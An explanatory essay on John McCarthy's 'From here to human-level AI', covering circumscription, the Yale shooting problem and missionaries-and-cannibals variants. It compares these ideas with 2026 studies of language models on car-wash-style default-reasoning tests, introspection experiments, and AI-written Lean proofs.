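# John McCarthy's "From here to human-level AI" (2007) and the deep-learning progress that followed

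## What the paper says and where its text comes from

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He named the field in 1955, in a proposal for the Dartmouth College conference that began organized research on it, and later invented the programming language Lisp. For most of his career he worked on giving computers common sense, which he hoped to do by writing down what people know in mathematical logic.

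John McCarthy's "From here to human-level AI" is a short paper about what separated the programs of his time from machines with a person's general ability. His main claim is that existing programs worked only on problems that a person had already narrowed down, and that human-level AI would need programs that could do this themselves. He listed the abilities they would require and suggested logical tools for building such programs. He published the final version in 2007, some years before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, came to dominate the field.

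### Three versions of the text

The paper began as a talk. KR's *Conference Schedule* (1996) lists it as the plenary invited talk on November 5, 1996, at a conference on knowledge representation, the study of how to put facts into a form that a program can reason with. The proceedings included a written version, McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* (1996), on pages 640 to 646. Eleven years later, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published McCarthy's *From here to human-level AI* (2007) on pages 1174 to 1182 of its December issue. dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists it in the contents of *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 171* (2007) near an essay by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, and next to one by Ben Goertzel on the possibility of a technological singularity.

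The free online text of McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* dates from between the two printings. It still includes his remark that he learned rather late that his talk needed a printable version, but it also cites a textbook from 1998. It cites a paper by Tom Costello as a draft, whereas the 2007 journal version lists the same paper as a published article. The examples and the remarks on neural networks discussed below come from the online text, and the journal version may word them differently.

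The 2007 abstract opens with two sentences that the intermediate abstract lacks, and the rest is almost identical. In those sentences McCarthy wrote that human-level AI will come, but that it almost certainly needs new ideas, so nobody can reliably predict the date: "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years". He was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century. McCarthy (2004) had already used the same pair of numbers in a set of lecture slides.

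### The goal and two routes to it

A month before the journal issue, McCarthy revised *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. In it he described the field's ultimate aim as writing programs that can "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as ...", which is what he meant by human-level AI. He thought a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about humans to pass for one in Alan Turing's test, where a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. He also saw little value in IQ scores for judging machines, because some tasks that go with high IQ in children, such as repeating a long string of digits, are trivial for a computer.

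The words "in the world" matter too. McCarthy thought that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1954 were the first to start programming computers for general intelligence, had been over-optimistic because their idea of the task was too limited. Their General Problem Solver treated solving a problem as turning one expression into another by permitted steps, but somebody still had to turn the problem into an expression.

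McCarthy saw two routes to human-level AI. One was to find out how the human intellect works and simulate it, which would take theoretical and experimental success in psychology and neurophysiology. He thought too little was known for this. Brain scans could show which areas consumed more glucose while a person did mental arithmetic, but he expected that to help only once someone could observe what happened inside those areas. The other route was to study the problems that the world presents to anything trying to achieve goals in it, and write programs that solve them. McCarthy took this route through logical AI, in which a program states what it knows as sentences of mathematical logic and decides what to do by inference. He called the two approaches a race and thought that each should eventually succeed, though in 2007 he added that "both racers seem to be walking".

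It is unclear where neural networks belong in this scheme. In 2004 McCarthy put them on the biological side and expected them to work eventually if they took a more general approach. But modern networks are only loosely based on the brain, and their builders get results by training them on data, with little help from neurophysiology. They may be closer to another approach McCarthy discussed in his conclusion, a computerized evolution that might produce "an intelligent but incomprehensible result". He called that approach intellectually lazy. He also said the logical approach would be worth pursuing even if another approach succeeded first, because it would give people an understanding of intelligence.

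### Who decides what matters

The paper's central distinction is between two situations a thinker can be in. In a bounded informatic situation, someone has decided beforehand which phenomena count. In McCarthy's example from science, celestial mechanics, an astronomer who computes an orbit from Newton's law of gravitation leaves out the gas escaping from a comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. If those turn out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. The situation is still bounded when the theory uses probabilities, because someone has to fix the set of possible outcomes.

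McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, gave examples from AI itself. In the "blocks world", a standard exercise for planning programs, one block is either on another or not, and the language cannot express that a block is partly on another. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections, had terms for diseases, symptoms and drugs but none for doctors, individual patients or events in time, so a physician could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died.

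A person going about ordinary life is in the common-sense informatic situation. The known facts are incomplete, and nothing limits in advance which facts may matter. McCarthy illustrated this with a story that physics teachers had long told about an exam question: find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner expects the student to read the barometer at the bottom and at the top and to calculate

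height = (difference in readings) × (density of mercury ÷ density of air),

where the readings are heights of the mercury column. Mercury is roughly 11,000 times as dense as air at ground level, so each millimetre of difference stands for about eleven metres of building.

Suppose a student drops the barometer from the roof and times the fall. By Galileo's law, s = ½gt², a three-second fall means a height of about 44 metres. To grade this answer, the examiner needs the law but also, as McCarthy pointed out, common-sense information about buildings, their shapes and their roofs. The method would fail on a pyramid. Another student compares the barometer's shadow with the building's and works out the height by proportion, which is sound if the sun has not moved much between the two measurements. Others lower the barometer on a string and measure the string, or climb down the wall on a rope and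 use the barometer as a ruler. One student offers the janitor the barometer in exchange for the height of the building. The examiner can grade that answer without physics, but needs some idea of what janitors know and what they might accept in exchange. Another student ignores the barometer, counts the stories and multiplies by ten feet.

A programmer who wanted to automate the grading could start by listing the relevant facts, such as air pressure and the two densities. Gravity and stopwatches would be added after the first unexpected answer, and barter after the answer involving the janitor. The programmer has to make each addition, and each one handles only an answer that somebody has already thought of. The Cyc project, begun by Douglas Lenat, tried to store common-sense facts on a very large scale. McCarthy thought it worthwhile to build knowledge into machines, but he did not expect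 more entries of the same kind to be enough. However many facts are stored, something still has to pick out the few that bear on a given problem, and the problem doesn't specify which ones they are.

The difficulty also arises outside perverse exam answers. McCarthy described a woman at a butcher's counter whose son is flying in that afternoon. She remembers that he likes steak and decides to check whether his plane is on time, which makes knowledge of airlines and telephone numbers relevant to buying dinner.

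People use bounded problems too, but they set them up themselves and can abandon them. A student who meets a barometer in a physics exam normally infers that it is there to measure air pressure, but can withdraw that conclusion if more facts come in. McCarthy called this kind of inference nonmonotonic reasoning. Similarly, a robot might use the simple blocks-world theory to plan a tower of real, slightly crooked blocks. McCarthy wanted a machine that could choose the simple theory and also notice when it no longer fit.

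This is why McCarthy complained that many researchers had redefined AI. If people choose the relevant facts, they have done part of the job that a human-level program would have to do. He credited MYCIN with better diagnoses than medical students or practicing doctors, as long as its users observed its limits, but knowing when to observe them took common sense that only the users had. He objected to treating such programs as the goal, though he did not deny that they were useful, because the field could then declare success without facing the hardest part. It would also leave programs what he called "brittle", meaning that they break down in situations their designers did not foresee.

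### Concepts without exact boundaries

Many of the concepts that people use in the common-sense situation have no exact boundary, yet they appear in statements that are definitely true. McCarthy called them approximate concepts. For many rocks, there is no fact of the matter about whether they are part of Mount Everest. Yet it is definitely true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit in 1953, and that McCarthy himself was never on the mountain.

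In *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, McCarthy argued that some rocks neither definitely belong to a mountain nor definitely lie outside it, and that more information would not settle the matter. Different people may refine the mountain's boundary in incompatible ways, and if they believed in a hidden true boundary, they would argue fruitlessly about who had come closer to it. He contrasted this with the question of whether George Mallory and Andrew Irvine reached the summit of Everest in 1924, which has an answer that someone may yet discover. A program that treated both cases as missing information would search for a boundary that does not exist.

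His other example was the welfare of a chicken. Feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it. Over ten years, though, is the bird better off living in poultry luxury until someone slaughters it, or escaping and taking its chances with starvation and foxes? McCarthy thought that no investigation of chickens would settle this. In the 2004 slides he wrote the easy part as a logical formula:

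Welfare(x, Result(Kill(x), s)) < Welfare(x, s)

In words, x's welfare is lower in the situation that results from killing x than in the situation s beforehand. A program can store this comparison and draw conclusions from it without having a value for either side, and often no such value exists.

McCarthy concluded that precise definitions of inherently approximate concepts are a waste of time. He also thought that numerical methods did not address the main difficulty. Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, could distinguish what the United States moderately wants from what it strongly wants, but it presupposes the concept of "the United States wants". He noted that some approximate concepts become exact in a narrow enough setting. For example, in a particular grocery, a lemon may be any small yellow fruit.

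### The rest of the list

In his summary McCarthy put the outstanding problems under seven headings:

- Common-sense knowledge of the world, where it was still unsettled what the knowledge consists of and how to represent it.
- Epistemologically adequate languages, which can express what a person or robot is actually able to learn.
- Elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a changed or added fact without starting the whole description again.
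- Nonmonotonic reasoning, for which he thought new systems might be necessary.
- Contexts as objects, so that a program can refer to the context in which it is reasoning and step outside it.
- Introspection, because AI systems will need to examine their own internal states.
- Action, where he expected a single solution to several puzzles about describing what events change.

An example helps explain the phrase "epistemologically adequate". McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, observed that a notation for the position and velocity of every particle in a gas is useless to someone who cannot obtain those numbers. But a three-year-old knows something useful about store clerks without knowing that a clerk is an employee. A program needs a way to represent such partial knowledge.

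McCarthy thought any approach to human-level AI would face these problems. He conceded that people do not seem to use logic as their basic internal representation, and that something else might work better for machines. He considered the neural networks he knew about "too primitive for the problems even to arise". He thought more ambitious networks would face the common-sense informatic situation, and would then need elaboration tolerance and some kind of mental model of the consequences of actions.

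The claim is stronger for some headings than for others. Any agent in the world has to cope with incomplete facts and change its mind. "Contexts as objects" is closer to a design for a logical program, and McCarthy's conclusion described the list as the tasks on the way to "human-level logical intelligence". He also doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for every item. It is therefore fairer to read the list as a set of abilities and to judge a neural network by whether it has them, regardless of its internal structure.

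### Deep learning, language models and reasoning models

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. In deep learning, a training algorithm adjusts the weights of a network with many layers to reduce errors in its output. The network learns which features to use, so programmers do not have to specify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose early layers may learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Unlike a logical program, which stores its knowledge as a list of sentences that a person can read, a trained network stores what it has learned in its weights.

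A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or correct answers in mathematics and programming. A reasoning model is a large language model that has learned to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation for each question. Anyone can give such a model the barometer question in plain English, including the part about the janitor, so McCarthy's remark that neural networks were too primitive for his problems to arise no longer holds.

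## Logic for conclusions that new facts can overturn

McCarthy doubted that people reason in logic internally. He used it anyway, partly because he saw mathematical logic as an account of how people ought to think, and partly for practical reasons. Anyone can give a new fact to a program that stores its knowledge as sentences, and several programs can use the same sentences. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1985) imagined a general database of common-sense facts for programs that nobody had written yet. He admitted that the work was difficult, and in the 2004 slides he called the logical approach "the most awkward—except for all the others that have been tried".

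Gottfried Leibniz, George Boole and Gottlob Frege, the founders of mathematical logic, had hoped to apply it to everyday reasoning. Its biggest success came in mathematics, where the facts are exact, and many researchers gave up on using it for common sense. McCarthy replied that critics often confused logic with a particular logical language, which is one choice of concepts and symbols for them. MYCIN's language had no term for a patient, but a programmer could add one without changing the rules of logic. He suggested that the pessimists try to prove a theorem about what logic, or some set of symbols, cannot express. He did not accept Gödel's incompleteness theorem as such a proof, because it concerns what a formal system can decide. The distinction between logic and a logical language is sound, but it means that no number of failed languages could count against logic, and it doesn't guarantee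 that a suitable language exists.

### Why ordinary deduction is too rigid

Ordinary deduction is monotonic, and a better choice of symbols cannot change that. If a sentence q follows from a set of facts A, it also follows from any larger set B that contains everything in A. McCarthy explained why in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, part of his 1980 paper on circumscription. Each step of a proof uses only premises, axioms and earlier steps, so a proof from A is also a proof from B.

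New facts can overturn everyday conclusions. Someone who hears about a bird infers that it can fly, then drops that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. A programmer can't list every exception to the rule that birds fly, such as penguins, ostriches, and birds with clipped wings. And if the exceptions were written into the rule, the program would have to prove that none of them held before using it.

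McCarthy (2006) explained in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that any real extension of logic must permit conclusions that are false in some models of the premises. In logic, a model is a state of affairs in which all the premises are true. Gödel proved in 1929 that any sentence true in every model of some premises has a proof from them, so ordinary logic already covers all the guaranteed conclusions. Nonmonotonic systems go further by preferring certain models and accepting whatever is true in those. Circumscription prefers models in which as few things as possible are abnormal.

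### Birds and penguins worked through

In 1982 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, challenged the advocates of logic to express what people know about which birds can fly. McCarthy answered with a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", which applies to aspects of a thing. A bird that is abnormal in its ability to fly can then still be normal in having feathers. A short version of his axioms, from the 2004 slides, has five sentences:

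1. ¬Ab(Aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x)
2. bird(x) → Ab(Aspect1(x))
3. bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect2(x)) → flies(x)
4. penguin(x) → Ab(Aspect2(x))
5. penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x)

Things do not fly unless they are abnormal in a first respect, and birds are abnormal in that respect. Birds fly unless they are abnormal in a second respect, as penguins are. Penguins do not fly unless they are abnormal in a third respect. Very little follows from these axioms by ordinary deduction, because they are consistent with a world in which every bird is abnormal in the second respect and no bird flies.

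Circumscription rules such worlds out. Let E(Ab, flies) stand for the five axioms together. The circumscribed theory is

E(Ab, flies) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀flies′ [E(Ab′, flies′) → ¬(Ab′ < Ab)]

where Ab′ < Ab means that everything abnormal under Ab′ is also abnormal under Ab, but not the other way round. The formula requires the axioms to hold, and it forbids any other choice of abnormal aspects and flying things that satisfies them with strictly fewer abnormalities. In this first version the predicates bird and penguin stay constant, while flies may vary.

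The result follows in three steps, assuming that all the aspects are distinct objects.

- Axiom 2 forces every bird to be abnormal in Aspect1, and axiom 4 forces every penguin to be abnormal in Aspect2.
- Nothing forces any further abnormality. If the flying things are exactly the birds that are not penguins, all five axioms hold with only those abnormalities, so this is the unique minimum.
- With Ab fixed at that minimum, axiom 1 grounds everything that is not a bird, axiom 3 makes every bird that is not a penguin fly, and axiom 5 grounds the penguins.

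Hence flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x).

Given the added fact bird(Tweety), a program that holds penguin constant still cannot conclude that Tweety flies, because Tweety may be a penguin. To draw the everyday inference, the program must let penguin vary as well. Axiom 4 makes every penguin abnormal in Aspect2, so minimizing abnormality leaves only the penguins that the facts require, and the program concludes flies(Tweety). If penguin(Tweety) is then added, axiom 4 makes Tweety abnormal in Aspect2, which blocks axiom 3. Nothing makes Tweety abnormal in Aspect3, so the program now concludes ¬flies(Tweety) by axiom 5, with no change to the axioms.

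The conclusions depend heavily on what may vary. In the 1985 draft, McCarthy noted that if bird, penguin and the other kinds all vary, and no fact names a particular bird, the minimum contains no birds. He proposed a "policy" database that would list what to minimise and what to vary, and called the idea "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory". A person has to write that policy, and so still makes some of the decisions about what matters.

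Such a default can be a convention rather than a statistic. In McCarthy's example, a customer who orders a bird cage can refuse to pay for one without a top, even though he never said that his bird could fly. A customer whose bird cannot fly, such as a penguin, is expected to say so. The convention works even if most of the birds in question cannot fly, and unlike a probability calculation, it needs no complete list of possible cases. However, circumscription cannot weigh evidence, and McCarthy thought it appropriate where the information permits "snap decisions".

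### Reasoning about what actions change

Actions raise three further problems. The frame problem is how to avoid stating everything that an event leaves unchanged. For example, carrying the barometer from the exam question to the roof does not change the height of the building. The ramification problem concerns side effects, such as the mercury in the barometer moving to the roof with it. The qualification problem is how to avoid stating every precondition of an action while still assuming that the unstated ones hold unless there is evidence against them. McCarthy's example was that airline passengers have to wear clothes, a requirement that travel agents do not mention.

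Circumscription seemed to offer a neat answer to the frame problem. A single axiom could express that facts persist unless something abnormal happens:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

If fact f holds in situation s, it still holds after action a, unless a is abnormal with respect to f in s. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed that minimising Ab can give the wrong answer, with an example that became known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person who is alive at the start. One more axiom describes the shot:

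Holds(loaded, s) → ¬Holds(alive, Result(Shoot, s)) ∧ Ab(alive, Shoot, s)

In the intended model, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the victim dies, which requires one abnormality, Ab(alive, Shoot, s₂), where s₂ is the situation after the wait. In another model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, which also requires one abnormality, Ab(loaded, Wait, s₁). Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are minimal, and the program can conclude only that one of the two stories is true. People reject the second story at once because nothing in it unloads the gun, but the formula minimizes abnormalities without regard to causes or the order of events. Later researchers fixed the example by adding one or the other of these considerations, which made the theory more complicated.

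McCarthy had hoped that a simple abnormality theory would be enough for all three problems, but wrote, "That didn't work out when I tried it". He still expected some common nonmonotonic mechanism to work. He cited Tom Costello's argument that simple abnormality theories can express as much as the more elaborate systems. By 2004 he considered the three problems "significantly solved" in his notation for actions, but conjectured that simple abnormality theories were not enough in any language. In 2006 he wrote that a sufficiently general way to do nonmonotonic reasoning was "still undiscovered".

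McCarthy also proposed extending logic by treating contexts as objects. For example, "Holmes" refers to a judge in the context of American legal history and to a poet in that of American literary history. From an outer context, a program can state that the poet is the judge's father. In 2004 McCarthy remarked that the approach "hasn't been popular", which he thought was "too bad".

### Default reasoning in language models

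For some years the best-known test of common sense in language was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2011. To answer each question, a system must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. If a trophy does not fit in a case because "it" is too small, "it" means the case, but if "it" is too big, "it" means the trophy. The designers hoped that only a system with knowledge of trophies and cases could answer both versions correctly. By 2019, language models with additional training on such questions were getting more than 90 percent right.

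The victory showed less than the test's designers had hoped. In *Dialectical language model evaluation*, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) listed reasons why high scores might not show common sense. For example, the questions might contain statistical clues, or the answers might have leaked into the training data. When they gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, both versions of the trophy sentence, it picked the wrong object each time. That model is long out of date, but the worry about leaked and guessable answers has shaped newer tests.

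In February 2026 a simpler question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models and found that only five answered correctly across repeated trials. The question is an everyday example of McCarthy's qualification problem. Walking is normally fine for a short distance, but the model has to account for the unstated precondition that the car must be at the car wash, which overrides that default.

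In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a correct answer proves less than it seems to, because a model that always recommends driving would also pass. They therefore tested whether the answer changes when the precondition no longer applies, for example when the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Their main test has 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a minimal edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. Five human raters judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the right action for each version. Each of ten models then chose between two options seven times per version.

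| | Chose the constrained option when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint was gone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were also used to select which scenarios stayed in the test. The better models still came close to them. No programmer had listed the exceptions for these scenarios, so the models were doing much of what McCarthy wanted from nonmonotonic reasoning. Their typical mistake was to keep applying a constraint after the edit had removed it. They did worse on constraints like the one in the car-wash scenario, where some object has to be at the destination. On average, they respected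 this type 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive in only 46 percent of trials.

An experiment with seven models whose weights are public suggests why. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The two curves had much the same shape in every model. The need for the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and in six of the seven models that shift was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly largely because it had little preference for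 walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. In McCarthy's axioms an exception blocks the default however strong the default is, but in these models it only shifted the preference, and a strong default could still outweigh it.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on a harder test. Its 1,145 questions hide an impossibility behind distracting numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 percent of the time, and eight models stayed below 30 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which led the paired test, scored 14.4 percent. The format partly explains the gap, because the paired test offers the right answer as one of two options, while here the model has to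 raise the objection itself. The researchers also selected questions that a strong model had already failed, so the scores do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Since every question contains a trap, a model that objected to everything could do well.

Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts without the misleading task, models that had failed could often supply them. Prompts can sometimes get models to use what they know. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in sets of 20 trials. It never answered correctly without further instructions, but succeeded in 85 percent of trials when it first had to spell out the situation and the task. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet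 4.6, reports that the same instructions worked in all 100 trials when used alone, but in at most 30 percent when they were part of a longer prompt. On the paired scenarios, only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that Li and colleagues had chosen in advance produced a statistically reliable gain, and it was small. Newer models may do better, but a fair test of them would also need paired scenarios.

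### Observing one's own reasoning

McCarthy also wanted programs to examine their own internal states, which people can do only to a limited extent. He thought many tasks did not need this, but that a reasoner should at least be able to judge how well it is using its thinking time. In 2004 he asked for a system that could reason about its own mental state at least as well as a human can.

Conversation alone cannot settle whether a language model does anything of the kind, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2025) instead tested whether models could detect a concept added to their activations, the numbers that pass through their layers. He recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted the activations for ordinary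 text. He then added the difference, which served as a pattern for the concept, to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

The models often reported the injection before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it, so they must have detected it from internal activity. Lindsey still called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and warned that a model may invent the rest of its description, such as how the thought felt. Later work has raised detection rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a replication in an open model and an experiment by Rivera and Africa, who used light additional training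 to reach 95.5 percent detection on concepts absent from the training. Their model had no false positives and named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time.

It is less clear what the models detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which also found the effect in open models, discusses evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. They may detect that something is odd without locating it. Even reliable detection of planted concepts would fall short of McCarthy's goal, since he wanted a program to use what it observed to manage its own reasoning.

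### Logic as a checker of proofs

Formal logic now has a large role in AI, but not the one McCarthy planned. AI systems write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of the main community library of Lean mathematics.

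An even larger project followed in October 2026. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by Axiom Math, describes how the company produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents at a time, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small slips in the published arguments and 34 more serious points where the new proof had to depart from them. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the team had to take another route for this result.

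In McCarthy's plan, a program would use inference to decide what to do. Here neural networks propose the steps, and logic verifies the result. This works so well partly because mathematics is a bounded informatic situation. The axioms, definitions and rules of inference are fixed before checking starts, and no outside fact can affect whether a step is valid. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Monotonicity is an advantage here, because a correct proof stays correct whatever anyone proves later. But Lean can confirm only that a theorem follows from the definitions in the file. People still have to judge whether those definitions capture what mathematicians mean by terms such as "finite simple group".

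## Elaboration tolerance and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle

McCarthy wrote a separate paper about one item on his list, elaboration tolerance. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) observed that people often need only a few extra sentences to adapt when a problem changes, and argued that programs should need no more. Adding a fact is the easiest change to accommodate, followed by changing a number. Changing the vocabulary is harder, for example when a previously permanent property, such as being a cannibal, becomes one that a person can lose.

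A program in the common-sense informatic situation never has all the relevant facts at the start, so McCarthy expected researchers using other methods to face the problem of elaboration tolerance too, though "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet". Elaboration tolerance also depends on nonmonotonic reasoning. A solver who hears nothing about oars assumes that the boat works, but must withdraw that assumption if told that an oar is missing.

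McCarthy studied the problem through a single puzzle and about 20 variants of it, much as geneticists study inheritance in fruit flies.

### The puzzle and its usual encoding

Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river, but their boat carries only two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. How can all six get across?

The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each position by three digits: the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. The first two digits run from 0 to 3 and the last is 0 or 1, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, some of which break the rule about eating. The standard solution takes eleven crossings:

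331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

The step people tend to miss is the sixth, from 110 to 221, where a missionary and a cannibal row back together.

Any programming student can write a search through 32 states, and a program that printed the line above would also solve the puzzle. Neither program shows much, because Amarel had already reduced the puzzle to three numbers. His encoding even includes part of the reasoning. The program calculates how many missionaries are on the far bank by subtracting the number on the near bank from three, which assumes that nobody drowns or wanders off. McCarthy called this assumption a law of conservation of missionaries. He wanted a program that could solve a whole family of variants from general knowledge about rivers and boats, without a person setting up each one as a new search.

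### Oars, larger groups and walking on water

Suppose there is one oar on each bank. One person can row with a single oar, but two people need both. A cannibal can row over alone and bring back the other oar, which leaves the original puzzle to solve. A missionary can't go, because the two missionaries left behind would be outnumbered by the three cannibals. A person can work out these two extra crossings with a moment's thought. Amarel's encoding has no digit for oars, so a programmer would have to redesign the states and the moves.

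If there are four missionaries and four cannibals, a boat for two can no longer get everyone across safely. A program that receives this change as an extra sentence then contains a contradiction, because it still includes the statement that there are three of each. People avoid this by revising the original statement. The new puzzle also requires a different kind of answer, a proof that no plan exists. McCarthy gave the general form of such a proof: find a property that is true at the start and false at the goal, and show that every safe move preserves it. Here the property can be membership in a list of the 11 arrangements that can be reached without anyone being eaten, which does not include the goal. The travelers can get two of each kind to the far bank, but every safe way of returning the boat takes them back to an earlier position or into a dead end. McCarthy suspected that a better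 property than a long list exists, and he wanted a program to be able to express the best argument.

Four of each can cross if one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ. The solver must have heard that Jesus walked on water and must count him as one of the four missionaries rather than a fifth. Once three cannibals are on the far bank, two ordinary missionaries row over while Jesus walks beside the boat. If he went ahead, he would be alone with three cannibals, and if he followed later, the two in the boat would be outnumbered when they landed. A program that allows only one action at a time cannot find this plan.

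### The cannibal who may steal the boat

In another variant, there is a probability of 1/10 that a cannibal alone in the boat will steal it. McCarthy wanted a program to infer that the travelers succeed with probability 0.9. But in the standard solution a cannibal rows alone four times, on the second, fourth, eighth and tenth crossings. The right answer depends on what the risk attaches to:

| What the 1/10 refers to | Chance that the standard solution works |
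|---|---|
| Each solo trip, independently | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |
| Each cannibal, who either always steals or never does | 0.9² = 0.81 at best |
| All the cannibals together, who are either thieves or not | 0.9 |

The middle figure applies if two cannibals share the four solo trips. A single cannibal cannot make all four, because the one who rows back on the fourth crossing is still on the starting bank when someone must bring the boat back from the far bank on the eighth.

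McCarthy knew that stealing on one occasion is different from being a habitual thief, and he suggested a rule that treats probabilities as independent by default. That rule does not give his figure of 0.9. The added sentence is easy to read but ambiguous, so a program could accept it without trouble and still give a wrong answer. A careful solver would also change the plan. If a missionary and a cannibal make the first crossing together, the missionary can row back, and the same change can be made at the end. Cannibals then make only two trips alone, and if each trip carries a separate risk, the chance of success rises from 0.66 to 0.81.

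### Brain surgery on axioms

In the logical notation that McCarthy used for actions, one axiom gives the capacity of the boat:

Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → 0 < Card(group) < 3

A group can cross from bank b₁ to bank b₂ in situation s only if it has at least one member and fewer than three. To let Jesus cross with two others, a programmer could leave him out of the count:

Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → 0 < Card(group \ {Jesus}) < 3

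McCarthy called editing axioms by hand "education by brain surgery". The programmer has to find the right axiom, know its exact form and change it, whereas a person only needs to hear the new fact. A bigger boat raises the same difficulty, because the old limit of 3 still applies after the programmer adds a second axiom with a limit of 4.

He also proposed a sentence that a programmer could simply add:

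Crossable(group, b₁, b₂, s) → Crossable(group ∪ {Jesus}, b₁, b₂, s)

Under the new sentence, if a group can cross, the same group can also cross with Jesus. McCarthy admitted that this looked like a cheat, since it has nothing to do with walking on water. It also contradicts the original capacity axiom, because if two ordinary missionaries can cross, the new sentence implies that they can cross with Jesus as a group of three. A program given both sentences would have to conclude that the two missionaries cannot cross at all.

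McCarthy admitted that he did not know how to write axioms in this notation that would tolerate "all (or even most)" of his variants of the puzzle, so the elaboration-tolerant language he wanted remained a goal.

### A later logic for the 19 variants

In *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003) worked through the 19 variants McCarthy had listed before he added a 20th, about tired rowers. They used TAL-C, a nonmonotonic logic with an explicit timeline. Following object-oriented programming, they sorted things into classes whose members share rules, and allowed a subclass to replace a rule it inherits. Each rule in the original description applies only if nothing has overridden it, much as McCarthy's birds fly only if they are not abnormal.

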